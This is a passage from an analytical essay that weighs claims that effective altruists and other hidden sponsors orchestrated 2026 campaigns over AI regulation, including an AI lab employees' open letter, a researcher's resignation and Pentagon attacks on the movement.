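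Much of that evidence comes from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that mainly promotes the cryptocurrency industry. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) found in June that the institute's first report offered little direct proof of a coordinated campaign, and that independent researchers had not found much either. OpenAI had identified some Chinese-linked influence operations, but Michigan Public called those findings limited. The letter also cites later news reports of a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding, so more evidence may emerge.

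By the summer, critics had variously blamed the hostility to data centres on three hidden sponsors: effective altruists, China, and Democratic operatives whom the Daily Wire linked to groups funded by George Soros. Each may have had some influence somewhere, but the people in Kenilworth marched because a company wanted to build a data centre in their town.

### The laboratory employees' letter

On 28 July about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow down automated AI development. They were responding to a security incident that OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face had disclosed a week earlier. Three months later the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, said it had evidence that effective altruists had planned the campaign in advance. Wang (2026) argued in *INVESTIGATION* that effective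 altruists had used the letter, the incident and an Anthropic researcher's resignation to gain "inordinate influence" over the debate.

According to Wang, two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, gave the letter "organizational support". Encode had sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, and its donors include Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. Wang's evidence about Guidelight concerns its leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler.

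The evidence of Hedley's ties to effective altruism is solid. Hedley has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015, spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Hedley also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Wang adds that Longview received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, but Bankman-Fried's companies collapsed more than a year before Hedley's time at Longview.

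The links to Adler are weaker. Adler once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist, but the institute champions technological progress and so is an unlikely participant in a plot to slow it down. In April, Adler also gave money to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which had backed Alex Bores in New York. Wang connects this to Anthropic because the company had funded the nonprofit behind the committee, though Anthropic had barred the use of its gifts for elections. Since Adler was giving money rather than receiving it, the donation is evidence of Adler's opinions and doesn't suggest that anyone paid for them.

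Wang has shown that at least one organiser belonged to the network and that one of the supporting groups took its money. The timing also suggests preparation, since it is hard to collect 1,300 signatures in a week without a contact list and a draft. This supports the claim of coordination, but organisers can prepare a letter without producing the signatories' opinions. To show that they had produced them, Wang would need evidence that, for example, signatories had not read the text or had signed because a funder or manager pressed them to. Wang relies instead on the organisers' careers and donations.

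Many effective altruists do work at the leading AI companies, often because they worry about what those companies are building, and some of them presumably signed the letter. People who share a philosophy and a workplace influence one another, which is a reason not to treat the 1,300 signatures as independent judgements. Still, the signatories were asking the government to slow down their own employers, and there were about ten times as many of them as there were current and former employees who had supported SB 1047.

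Wang also suggests that money influenced Congress's response. Two days after the incident became public, Ted Lieu introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI systems, and Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of another AI bill. Anthropic ranks second among contributors to Lieu's campaign committee for 2025–26 and first among contributors to Obernolte's. However, Lieu had written in January 2023, well before that election cycle, that he was "freaked out" by unregulated AI. His co-author on the bill was Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had signed Gooden's letter about foreign influence two days earlier.

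The Anthropic researcher was Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September, two months before his shares in the company would have vested. More than a hundred million people saw his post about it within a day. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel at first took the story at face value, but later concluded that a network of effective altruists had orchestrated the publicity. His *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) described Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who had belonged to the network before joining OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, news reports were wrong to present him as a programmer who had suddenly become alarmed by his work. But Goertzel also thought that Coxon's fear was "heartfelt", and it probably was, since by this account Coxon held the belief before taking the job, and he gave up shares because of it.

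### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In mid-September the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) reported the post alongside remarks by two senior officials. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had called its ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian".

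These statements are much cruder than earlier versions of the charge. Brendan Bordelon and Dean Ball had named donors, grants and drafts that others could check. The officials identified no bill, payment or invented supporter, and Hegseth was complaining about pressure on the military, not about who had written a law. Their most specific suggestion is that the movement is un-American. It did begin in Oxford, and a 2024 survey of its members found that 70% leaned left. That helps explain why it is an easy target for a Republican administration, but neither fact has any bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

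The same month, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared AI safety experts to the "censorship industry", its term for the researchers and officials who worked on online disinformation. It objected to proposals to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and singled out METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its evidence included the METR chief executive's support for open borders and METR's work with RAND. It stressed that RAND gets more than half its money from the federal government, which is hard to reconcile with the older complaint that a few private donors had captured RAND.

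Forlini reported that opponents of regulation were attacking effective altruism to discredit broader concern about AI before it led to legislation. If that was their aim, it is not clear that they succeeded. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and Forlini thought that hostility to AI had grown since the administration's campaign began.

The poll cannot show how the campaign affected opinion, because pollsters did not ask the same question before the attacks started. Even a rise could have had other causes. The summer's security incident, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation were all in the news, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had given loud warnings the week before Forlini's article. The attacks may have reassured some people while events alarmed many more. The poll also does not show how many respondents had heard of effective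 altruism. A pollster could test the effect by showing the Pentagon's statements to a random half of a sample and comparing the two halves' answers.

The figure is also a problem for some of the movement's defenders. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's view that stories of extinction had failed to resonate with the public is weaker evidence against Sacks's theory if 63% take the danger at least fairly seriously. People can see a moderate risk of extinction and still worry more about their jobs, so the poll does not contradict Seismic's ranking. It also does not show how much the safety movement's years of warnings contributed to the 63%.

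### Too close to the companies

Coefficient Giving has said little in reply. It declined to comment for an April article in The Philadelphia Inquirer about the safety movement's turn to public campaigns. Its fullest account of its place in the field is still the article it published in October 2025. An organisation that funds so much of the field could reasonably explain itself more often, particularly when the government is attacking the philosophy behind its work.

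Other critics accused effective altruists of being too friendly to the industry. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued in November that the movement was too entangled with the AI industry and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and that "humanists" should lead instead. The movement's ties to the industry include its donors' stakes in Anthropic and the many members who work in the laboratories. Sacks had used some of the same ties to argue that effective altruists and Anthropic were pushing for too much regulation.

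The history of SB 1047 partly supports Williams, since Anthropic persuaded Wiener to remove a proposed regulator from the bill. But groups controlled by the industry would hardly have kept campaigning for the bill while OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and Encode did.
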